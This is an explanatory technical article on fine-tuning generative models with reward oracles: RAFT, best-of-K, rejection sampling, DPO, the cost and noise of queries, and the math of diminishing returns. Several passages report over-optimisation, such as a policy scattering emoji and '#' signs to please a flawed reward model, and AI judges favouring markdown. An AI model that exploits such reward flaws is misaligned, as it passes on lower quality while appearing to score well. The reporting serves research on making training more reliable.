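# Fine-tuning generative models with few reward queries: ranking every sample compared with choosing what to ask

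## Reward oracles, fine-tuning and what a query costs

A generative model is a computer program trained on a large collection of text, images, proteins or other objects to produce new ones. The best-known kind, the large language model, responds to a text called the prompt by writing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models in stages. In pre-training, as Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the network learns to predict missing or following words in a huge amount of text, and the training isn't aimed at any particular use. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset that developers have chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions or writing code that runs.

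Some of that data consists of examples people wrote. Much of the rest comes from the model itself. It produces outputs, a reward oracle judges them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The oracle can be a program, another model, a person or a laboratory test. A query is a request to the oracle, either to score one output or to choose between two. A training run's query budget is the total number of queries it may use.

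Two families of methods use this query budget differently. In ranking-based fine-tuning, such as RAFT, the oracle scores many outputs for every prompt, and training uses the ones that rank highest. In selective querying, also called active learning, a formula called an acquisition rule picks the outputs or pairs expected to be most informative, and the oracle evaluates only those. The choice between them matters a great deal when each answer takes a chemist a week, but hardly at all when the oracle is a program that answers in milliseconds.

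### What training tries to achieve

The model under training is called the policy, because the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by reward. For a prompt x, the policy π gives every possible output y a probability π(y|x). The model as it stood before fine-tuning is the reference model, written π₀ here. The usual objective is to choose π so as to

maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

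where r(x, y) is the reward for output y, and E stands for the average over prompts and over outputs sampled from the policy. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one samples outputs from the policy and averages log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models are identical. The constant β sets the price of moving away. A policy that simply discarded the worse three quarters of the reference model's outputs, and kept the rest in proportion, would have a KL divergence of log 4, about 1.39. At β = 0.1 that would cost it 0.14 units of reward.

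The penalty is there because most oracles are imperfect. If a model is optimised hard enough against a flawed score, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation, and staying close to the reference model limits it. The objective's exact solution is a policy that gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). So if one output's reward is higher than another's by β, training should multiply the odds of the first relative to the second by e, about 2.7.

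Many oracles return no number at all. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to mark one out of ten, and the standard way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),  with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the output with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Developers train a reward model by adjusting r to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

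The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show which of two answers is better, but not whether both are bad. This also causes a problem for selective methods, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Two reward models can give the same output quite different scores and still agree about every comparison, so a difference between their scores doesn't prove that they are uncertain. Their system measures uncertainty about pairs instead. Bradley–Terry also assumes a single scale of quality, so it cannot represent a group of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

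### Four ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers supply a prompt with a good output, and training raises the probability of that output token by token. This calculation doesn't use a reward, but developers can still use an oracle to choose which outputs go into the training set. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists this as rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

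PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method. The model being fine-tuned, called the policy, generates outputs, and each output gets a score. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected score. The advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set ratio, often 20%, in one round. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns from outputs sampled from the current version of the model, so it needs new scores throughout the run.

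GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does not use the value model. It samples a group of K outputs, called candidates, for the same prompt. It then computes each candidate's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the candidate's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four candidates for a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the four queries contribute nothing to the update.

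DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the better one. It needs no separate reward model. The exact solution above allows one to write the reward as β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and inside the Bradley–Terry formula that term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

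−log σ( β · log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β · log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] )

with y₁ the preferred output. Training lowers this loss by raising the preferred output relative to the other one, in each case compared with the reference model. The pairs may come from any source, and a developer can go over them several times without asking the oracle again. This makes DPO a natural partner for an expensive oracle.

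### Kinds of oracle and their prices

Program checks are the cheapest source of reward where they apply. Wu's survey mentions compilers, unit tests and simple rules, such as those the Chinese company DeepSeek used to check the accuracy and format of answers when training its reasoning model R1. Each query uses the computing time of one run, and a deterministic check returns the same verdict every time. But no program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful, and a weak set of tests will pass wrong code.

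A learned reward model applies to more tasks. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer, trained on past human choices, that reads an output and returns a number in a single pass. An AI judge is a general language model instructed to compare outputs and give a verdict, often after long reasoning. Xu and colleagues timed one of each on the same test sets. Their reward model, which compares pairs, ran on four A100 graphics processors and judged the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench in 107 seconds, with 87.3% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 as judge, at up to 200 requests a minute, took 1,113 seconds and reached 92.3%. On the harder RM-Bench, with 11,943 pairs, the reward model took 518 seconds and reached 68.0%, while the judge took 5,642 seconds and reached 88.1%. The judge was about ten times slower on both, and its gain in accuracy depended heavily on the material. On the hardest part of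 RM-Bench, which includes pairs where style and substance favor different answers, the reward model scored 44.9%, which is worse than chance, and the judge scored 78.9%.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prices a human comparison at about $1, sometimes more than $10, and an AI judgement at less than one cent.

The dollar figure is plausible given what raters are paid. They earned an average of $15 an hour in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) and $16 in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025). Professional annotators took 45.2 seconds per two-way choice in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025). At those wages, one person's opinion costs 19 or 20 cents. But researchers seldom rely on a single opinion. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five people judged each comparison, which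 would cost between 57 cents and a dollar in wages, before any platform fee.

Discarded work adds to the cost. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" in a sentence was singular or plural. Crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable examples, because the researchers had to pay every worker and kept the answers of only some.

Simple labels cost far less than comparisons of long answers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid people 8.3 cents per item to label short German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did the same job for a tenth of a cent per item. Both prices are much lower than Lambert's, but the human labels again cost close to a hundred times as much as the model's.

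Laboratory experiments have no typical price. Scoring a designed protein, for example, requires making and measuring it, and the cost depends on the protein, the measurement and how many designs fit on one plate. Results usually take days or weeks.

Delay matters as well as price, because a selective method uses earlier answers to choose its next questions. With a reward model, a developer can run a new round of questions every few seconds. According to Lambert, human data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, so the developer can revise the questions perhaps six times. A method that needs a hundred rounds of one question each can't work on that schedule, even if it asks few questions in total.

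### How far the answers can be trusted

Preference judgments vary between people, and the same person's judgments vary over time. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same answers again after three days and preferred the same one in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first found one answer much better, but only 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, when they had found it slightly better. These samples are small, but the pattern is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. It is a problem for methods that seek out close comparisons, because these take as many queries as any others but give the least repeatable answers.

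Random errors of this kind become less common when several people answer the same question. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. The extra raters are expensive for the accuracy they add, and a developer might do better to spend the same money on new comparisons.

Lambert describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and AI data as less noisy but more biased. In *TaP*, AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small test with 30 pairs, each comparing a markdown answer with headings and bullet points to one in plain prose. Four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did. Asking such a judge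 three times, or asking three such judges, does not remove this error, and a policy trained on their verdicts will learn to produce bullet points.

### Four counts

Claims that a method is "efficient" are hard to compare because papers variously count prompts, generated outputs, oracle queries or training examples kept. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated four outputs for each of up to 16,800 prompts, or up to 67,200 outputs in all. They used a GPT model as the oracle and obtained about 1,700 scores from it. With these they trained a surrogate reward model, which labelled the rest, and they then trained on some 15,000 preference pairs. The number of pairs was about nine times the number of oracle queries, and the query count leaves out nearly all the generation.

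In a simpler case with 1,000 prompts and 16 candidates for each, a developer who ranks everything needs 16,000 scores, while one who asks about a single pair per prompt needs 1,000 comparisons. The table shows the price of both, assuming a score costs as much as a comparison. The speeds of the reward model and the AI judge are those Xu and colleagues measured, and the reward model's price assumes that each graphics processor rents for $2 an hour. The other prices are Lambert's. The human hours assume a single rater who spends 45 seconds on each query.

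| | Score all 16 candidates | Ask about one pair per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Generated outputs | 16,000 | 2,000 to 16,000 |
| Oracle queries | 16,000 scores | 1,000 comparisons |
| Training examples kept | 1,000 top-ranked outputs | 1,000 preference pairs |
| Bill with a reward model | about $1.40; 10 to 12 minutes | about 9 cents; 40 seconds |
| Bill with an AI judge | up to $160; about 2 hours | up to $10; 6 to 8 minutes |
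| Bill with human raters | about $16,000; 200 hours | about $1,000; 13 hours |

At the expert rate of $10 per query the human bills become $160,000 and $10,000.

The queries in the two columns yield different amounts of information. Scoring 16 candidates orders all 120 possible pairs, while one comparison orders only one. If the oracle can only compare, finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons in a knockout tournament, and sorting them all takes at least 45. A fairer test gives both methods the same number of queries. With 1,000 scores, a developer can rank 16 candidates for each of 62 prompts, or two candidates for each of 500.

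### What it costs to ask less

The range in the second row of the table doesn't make clear where most of the extra computation in selective querying comes from. A developer who queries a random pair generates only two outputs per prompt, but one who wants the most instructive pair out of 16 outputs has to generate all 16 and then do whatever computation picks the pair, such as running and retraining a surrogate reward model.

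If each output costs a tenth of a cent to generate, the selective method spends $14 more on generation than random pairs would. That is negligible next to a $1,000 bill for human comparisons, and the method pays for itself if careful choice makes the comparisons even 2% more useful. If the oracle is a reward model instead, scoring all 16,000 candidates costs $1.40. Making fewer queries saves at most $1.31, so any serious effort to choose between candidates costs more than it saves.

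Well-chosen queries can each take longer to answer, which a count of queries doesn't capture. Xu and colleagues ran two evaluations, each sending 719 RewardBench pairs to their AI judge. The whole evaluation took 361 seconds when they picked the pairs at random and 540 seconds when they picked the pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain. The second run took longer because the judge wrote longer reasoning on harder cases.

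Comparing acquisition rules is expensive because each rule needs its own answers and each run must be repeated to average out luck. Hakimi and colleagues tested four rules on four classifiers with ten random seeds, which makes 160 runs of 500 selected labels for each source of labels. Buying new human labels for every run would have meant 80,000 labels, or about $6,600 at the price they paid. Instead, they collected labels for 3,800 comments once, for $316, and revealed each label when a rule selected that comment. At Lambert's price, 80,000 comparisons of long answers would cost $80,000.

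That trick works for a fixed set of comments but not for a generative model, which produces new, unjudged outputs in every run. Most studies of selective fine-tuning therefore use a simulated oracle, a reward model or AI judge that scores outputs on demand in place of human raters. One example is the GPT model that produced Chen and colleagues' 1,700 scores. Simulated oracles make repeated experiments affordable and let researchers compute what full ranking would have achieved, which would be too expensive to find out with human raters.

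Reward oracles that stand in for people also make the task easier than it is. A reward model gives the same answer on different days, while the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often did not. If the experimenter uses the Bradley–Terry formula to draw noisy choices from the reward model, the noise follows exactly the distribution that the learning method assumes. And if an AI judge both supplies the training labels and grades the finished policy, a bias toward markdown is rewarded in training and again in evaluation.

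## Sampling, scoring, keeping the best and training on it

In the simplest kind of ranking-based fine-tuning, the developer trains the model only on the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt. Dong, Xiong and colleagues called this reward-ranked fine-tuning in *RAFT* (2023) and tested it on a language model and an image generator. Most later methods of this kind change one or two of its steps.

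### The RAFT loop

One round of RAFT goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Sample K candidates for each prompt from the current policy. A setting called the temperature controls how varied they are.
3. Have the reward oracle score every candidate.
4. For each prompt, keep the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the policy on the kept outputs with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

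The next round starts from the new policy, and the rounds continue until the reward stops rising.

Steps 2 to 4 are best-of-K sampling. A developer can also use best-of-K without training, by generating and scoring K answers for each user request, but each response then takes K times as much compute to generate. RAFT does the extra sampling during training instead. The policy learns to imitate the best of its K candidates, and the improved policy generates the next round's candidates.

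The score is used only to pick the best candidate. Four candidates with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same update as four with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 400. In PPO, by contrast, the size of the reward affects the size of the update, so a badly scaled reward model can distort training. Ranking within a prompt also suits reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, whose scores can shift by any amount from one prompt to the next. Dong and colleagues describe a variant that generates one output per prompt and keeps the highest-scoring outputs in the batch. They mostly avoided it because such scores aren't comparable across prompts.

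They also tested whether ranking makes training less sensitive to noise. When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, RAFT's training curve hardly changed, while PPO learned much more slowly and ended with a lower true reward. Noise sometimes puts the second- or third-best candidate into the training set, but that candidate is usually still better than the policy's average output. For this test they left out the reward recentring they normally used to stabilise PPO, which may have made PPO look worse.

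RAFT has no KL penalty by default, but a developer can add one by ranking the candidates on an adjusted score:

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Suppose β is 0.1. Candidate A has a reward of 2.0, and the policy is 148 times as likely to produce it as the reference model is. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so A's adjusted score is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. Candidate B has a reward of 1.8, but the policy is only 2.7 times as likely to produce it, so its adjusted score is 1.7 and it ranks above A. The adjustment requires running both models over every candidate, but no more queries to the oracle. It also makes the scale of the reward matter again, since doubling every reward would halve the penalty's relative weight.

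RAFT also needs less memory than PPO, which usually keeps four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. In RAFT, generation, scoring and fine-tuning are separate jobs, so a developer can load one model, save its results and then load the next.

### The 2023 language model experiment

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards, on the preferred answers in a public dataset of about 112,000 human choices between two chatbot answers. They then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters, which matched about 75% of the human choices held back for testing. Each RAFT round used 2,048 prompts.

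The table shows the average reward on 4,608 test prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the preferred chatbot answers in a held-back part of the dataset, so lower is better.

| Model | Test reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, original | −0.435 | 4.781 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (starting point) | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 (chosen baseline) | 2.077 | 4.156 |
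| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, K = 8, temperature 1.0 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 0.85 | 2.329 | 3.953 |

The paper mainly compares RAFT's reward of 2.294 with PPO's 2.077. But PPO with the weaker KL penalty reached 2.16, which cuts RAFT's lead from 0.22 to 0.13 and puts PPO slightly ahead of RAFT with K = 8. That setting had the worst perplexity of the fine-tuned models, which is presumably why Dong and colleagues preferred the other as their baseline. Because of memory limits, they also trained PPO with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. RAFT updated the whole model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

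All the rewards in the table come from the same reward model that guided the training, so the researchers also asked seven people and GPT-4 to compare answers to 100 test prompts. The people, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred RAFT with K = 32 on 66 prompts and the chosen PPO baseline on 14, with 20 ties. GPT-4 chose RAFT by 65 to 32. The people preferred RAFT by only 44 to 32, with 24 ties, when it was compared with the PPO setting with the higher reward. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. GPT-4 chose RAFT by 69 to 28 in the same comparison.

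Adding a KL penalty to RAFT lowered the reward slightly, from 2.143 with no penalty to 2.029 at β = 0.1 with K = 8. The policy stayed closer to the reference model, and perplexity hardly changed.

### Counting the queries

Dong and colleagues report training time but say little about the number of scores. With 2,048 prompts and 32 candidates for each, one round requires 65,536 scores. The next table gives the total for each setting, calculated from the number of rounds it needed before the reward levelled off.

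| K | Scores per round | Rounds | Total scores | Examples kept | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,384 | 15–18 | 246,000–295,000 | 31,000–37,000 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 10–12 | 328,000–393,000 | 20,000–25,000 | 6.05 |
| 32 | 65,536 | 10–12 | 655,000–786,000 | 20,000–25,000 | 7.05 |

The run with K = 32 used about two and a half times as many scores as the run with K = 8 and gained 0.15 in reward, which suggests that extra candidates bring diminishing returns. It took only two hours longer, partly because it needed fewer rounds. The fastest PPO run took about 8.7 hours.

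With human raters, the same run would cost between $655,000 and $786,000 at Lambert's price of about $1 per judgement. At 45 seconds each, the judgements would take 8,200 to 9,800 hours. Asking for comparisons instead of scores would barely reduce the number of judgements, since a knockout tournament between 32 candidates takes 31 comparisons. If the human data arrived weekly, ten to twelve rounds would take about three months.

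People supplied the original judgements in this experiment, about 118,000 comparisons used to train the reward model. The reward model then answered roughly six times as many queries in a single run, and it could answer more for the next run at almost no cost. But RAFT also selects for the reward model's mistakes. In an early version of the experiment, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon began putting them in random places. Dong and colleagues noticed that the kept answers were becoming less varied, and they cleaned or deleted the affected answers before training. This is easier in RAFT than in PPO because the kept answers are an ordinary dataset that people can read.

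Inspection won't catch every error. In a further test, the researchers treated the score from their 3-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained policies against weaker reward models. The true reward rose and then fell, while the weaker model's score kept rising or held steady. RAFT's true reward peaked higher than PPO's, but it then dropped sharply with the weakest reward model, which was built on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The drop was much smaller with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model.

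### The same loop for images

RAFT works with any generator whose outputs an oracle can score. Dong and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes an image by removing random noise step by step. The model normally produces images 512 pixels wide and often fails at 256. They used ten one-word prompts, such as "cat" and "truck", and a small network that scores how attractive an image looks. They kept one image in 20, so a round with ten prompts took 200 scores.

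RAFT raised the average score from 4.63 to 6.14 in 8.4 minutes of training on one graphics processor. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, took 415 minutes to reach similar scores. DDPO treats every noise-removal step as a separate decision, while RAFT treats the finished image as a single choice. The fiftyfold difference in computing time comes from a narrow repair task with ten prompts, and it doesn't show which method needs fewer scores.

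Generating the candidates can take much longer than training on them. In *Fake it till You Make it* (2025), Liu, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the same image model on outputs chosen from ten per prompt. Sampling took 24 hours and training took two. They argue that RAFT overfits over several rounds because its reward model stays fixed. They train a reward model to distinguish the generator's images from a small set of good ones, and retrain it each round as the generator improves.

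### Relatives of RAFT

Several methods generate outputs, select some and train on them. One of these, expert iteration (2017), predates RAFT and finds good outputs by search. According to *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), the original version used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations before choosing one, and then trained the policy to imitate the result. RAFT uses plain sampling instead of search.

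STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" of Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), applies to questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer once for each question, and the developer keeps the reasoning if the answer is right. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint, and the developer adds any successful attempt to the training set with the hint removed. Without the hints, the model would get no training signal from questions it couldn't already solve. Each round restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting, and trains it on the new set.

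Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 9,741 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. It answered 72.5% of the test questions correctly, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. A question needs at most two checks per round, and each check compares the model's answer with the one in the dataset, so training needs no new labels. But the check covers only the final answer, and when Singh and colleagues tried the hints, they got many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

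In ReST (reinforced self-training), the developer generates and scores one large batch of outputs, then fine-tunes on it several times, raising the minimum score for inclusion each time. Three passes over one batch take a third of the queries needed to score a new batch for each pass. But the later passes train on outputs from an older policy, and the current policy may no longer make the same mistakes.

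Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as mathematics and programming problems. Their version keeps the correct outputs and, like STaR, restarts from the base model in every round. Compared with continuing from the previous round's model, restarting gave similar results on the trained task and much better results on other tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first couple of rounds.

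### Copying best-of-K more closely

RAFT trains on the winners of best-of-K, and one can write down exactly which distribution they come from. Let p be the share of the reference model's outputs that are no better than output y. If any single output is rare, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show that best-of-K produces y with probability

π₀(y|x) · K · p^(K−1)

For K = 8, an output better than 90% of the others becomes 3.8 times as likely, and a median output becomes one-sixteenth as likely. The formula has the same form as the solution of the usual training objective when the reward is log p and β is 1/(K − 1), so raising K has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. The reward's scale has no effect here either, because p depends only on rank.

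Fine-tuning on the winners moves the policy toward this distribution by making every winner more likely. It has less effect on poor outputs the policy still produces, because none of them appears in the training set. BOND (best-of-N distillation) adds a second loss term, which samples from the policy and makes outputs less likely if best-of-K would rarely choose them. Used alone, this term can narrow the policy to too few kinds of output, so Sessa and colleagues weight the two terms equally. In a summarisation test, the equal mixture produced higher-ranking outputs than training on winners alone.

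BOND also avoids choosing a large K at the start. Taking the best of two samples from a policy that already imitates best-of-2 amounts to best-of-4, and five such rounds would give best-of-32 if the policy copied each one perfectly. The practical version draws one sample from the policy and two from a slowly moving average of its recent versions, so each training step needs three scores per prompt. On Gemma 7B, a small Google model, it gained more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1.

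### Rejection sampling in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Developers usually call this kind of training rejection sampling, whether they keep the best of K candidates or every candidate that passes a test. Meta used best-of-K for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the first four versions trained with reward models built from human preferences used rejection sampling alone, and the fifth added PPO. Rejection sampling draws K answers to a prompt from a policy that stays fixed for the round, while PPO draws one answer from a policy that changes at every step.

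Meta sampled answers only from its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on the same selected answers, so it could use one set of scores to train several models. Dong and colleagues had tried this earlier on a smaller scale. When they trained GPT-Neo-2.7B on its own best outputs, its reward rose from −1.23 to 0.210, but training it on LLaMA-7B's best outputs raised the reward to 0.739.

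Meta also found that training only on the best samples from the latest round could damage older skills. The third version of the model was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions. Adding the best samples from all previous rounds to the training set fixed the problem.

For Llama 3, Meta sampled 10 to 30 candidates per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It followed supervised fine-tuning with DPO and repeated the whole cycle six times. Training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on code it had generated didn't help and sometimes made it worse. So Meta ran the code through syntax checks and unit tests, had the model revise what failed, and kept only the dialogues that passed.

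Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score answers that mixed code and ordinary text for correctness and style. Keeping only answers with perfect scores lowered benchmark results at first, mainly because it removed too many of the hard prompts, so Meta had to revise some of the most difficult answers until they passed.

### Rejection sampling in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, many developers used rejection sampling after reinforcement learning to turn what a model had learned into a dataset. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model with reinforcement learning, sample from it, filter the outputs for correctness and clarity, and mix those that pass with other data, often to make about 800,000 examples in total. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), developers put this step between two stages of reinforcement learning. They sampled four candidates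 per prompt, kept about a million examples that passed checks of the answer and other qualities, and trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on them. They did this because reinforcement learning improved reasoning but was an inefficient way to produce it in bulk.

Much of the recent work concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by using software. The output to be judged is a trajectory, the full record of what the model did. *Marathoner* (2026) had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks with three sets of tools and kept the 40,820 successful trajectories to train a 9-billion-parameter model. If Kimi K3 tried every task once with each set, about 26% of its 159,000 attempts succeeded. *K2-Horizon* (2026) likewise used fine-tuning data written by other companies' models, mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and reused the correct trajectories late in training.

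*WHALE* (2026) is closer to RAFT, because the model learns from its own attempts and the loop repeats. It samples several trajectories per prompt and trains on all those that a verifier accepts. It therefore keeps nothing from a prompt the model can't solve and may keep many trajectories from an easy one, whereas RAFT keeps the top-ranked of K outputs for every prompt, even if all K are bad.

Filtering can prevent serious damage to a model trained on its own samples, even when the training improves it only slightly. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on its own trajectories, with and without rejection sampling. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered trajectories, and 0.421 after training on filtered ones.

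Discarding every failure also wastes useful material, since a long attempt can contain many good steps before one fatal mistake. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step of the failed attempts. They kept these attempts in the training set but didn't train the model to reproduce the steps judged wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, ordinary rejection sampling improved the success rate by 2.4%, and the step-by-step version improved it by 3.7%, to 32.2%. The extra gain required many more queries, because the judge had to assess individual steps as well as the result.

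Some developers use rejection sampling to combine several specialised models into one. *MintAct* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for mobile, desktop, web and visual tasks. An AI judge selected about 90,000 of their trajectories, which were then used to fine-tune a single model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained more than ten specialists with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, but combined them without selecting the best outputs. The final model generated its own outputs and learned to match the specialists' probabilities for every next token, which gave it a detailed training signal at each token.

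## Why extra samples per prompt buy less and less

Sampling more candidates per prompt (a larger K) gives RAFT better outputs to train on, but each added candidate helps less than the one before. If rewards follow a normal distribution, going from one candidate to two raises the best candidate's average reward by 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 31 to 32 raises it by about 0.01. If the reward oracle is flawed, extra candidates can eventually make the selected outputs worse.

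### Selection as a change of reward

The formula behind BOND shows which outputs best-of-K favours. Let F(r) be the share of the policy's outputs that score r or less. If ties are rare, the winners follow a distribution proportional to

π₀(y|x) · F(r)^(K−1) = π₀(y|x) · exp((K−1) · log F(r))

Training on winners therefore acts like training with a KL penalty, with (K−1) · log F(r) in place of r/β. For K = 8, this reshaped reward is −4.85 for a median output, −0.74 for one at the 90th percentile and −0.07 for one at the 99th. Selection multiplies the odds of the 90th-percentile output against the median one by 61, but the odds of the 99th-percentile output against the 90th by only 1.9. It therefore removes mediocre outputs much faster than it separates good ones from excellent ones. With K = 32, the factor of 1.9 rises to 19.

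*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for any rule that accepts outputs with a probability that rises with their score or rank. The accepted outputs solve the KL-penalised problem with the logarithm of the acceptance probability as the reward. When the rule keeps only the best of K, the paper's formula gives a reward of (K−1) · log F. The next sentence in the paper prints K · log F by mistake. That expression would describe the best of K + 1, and the paper's own example with two candidates gives log F, which matches (K−1) · log F.

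The result is most useful for image generators that work by removing noise. Nobody can compute the probability of a finished image under such a model, so training can't use an explicit KL penalty on finished images. Selecting among samples applies that penalty implicitly.

A developer who wants the exact solution for the original reward can accept each output with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the output's reward and r_max is the highest possible reward. This can take a very large number of queries, because at β = 0.1 an output one unit below the maximum has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted. Best-of-K always keeps one output in K, so it needs only K queries for each output it keeps.

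### How fast the gains shrink

A short calculation shows why the gain grows so slowly. Take K normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, measured from their mean. For any positive t, exp(t · max) is no larger than the sum of the K terms exp(t · r), and that sum averages K · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

E[max] ≤ (log K)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log K). To double this bound, a developer has to increase K to K⁴, for example from 8 to 4,096.

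Dong and colleagues bound the gain at B√(log K / 2) for rewards that lie within a range of width B. They cite the diminishing return as a reason to repeat RAFT in rounds instead of using one huge K. The bound is very loose, since at K = 8 it already allows a gain of 1.02B, more than the whole range.

The next table gives the actual averages for normal rewards. The third column shows the improvement over the previous row per added candidate, starting from a single candidate.

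| K | Average winner, in σ above the mean | Gain per added candidate | Chance of beating one new output | KL divergence from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.23 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.04 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.02 | 97.0% | 2.50 |

Doubling the gain of best-of-8 takes about 275 candidates, or 34 times as many scores. That is fewer than the bound implies, but still a poor return on the extra scoring.

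The fourth column is K/(K+1), the probability that the highest-scoring of K + 1 outputs is among the K given to best-of-K. The last column is log K − (K−1)/K, the average logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies the winner's probability. If u is the winner's percentile, as a fraction, that factor is K · u^(K−1). Its logarithm is log K + (K−1) · log u, and log u averages −1/K among winners.

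*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this KL formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had used it for years as if it were always exact. It is exact for a continuous range of outputs without ties, and nearly exact when the K samples are unlikely to include the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2K(K−1)δ. For K = 32 and a δ of one in a million, the error is at most about 0.002.

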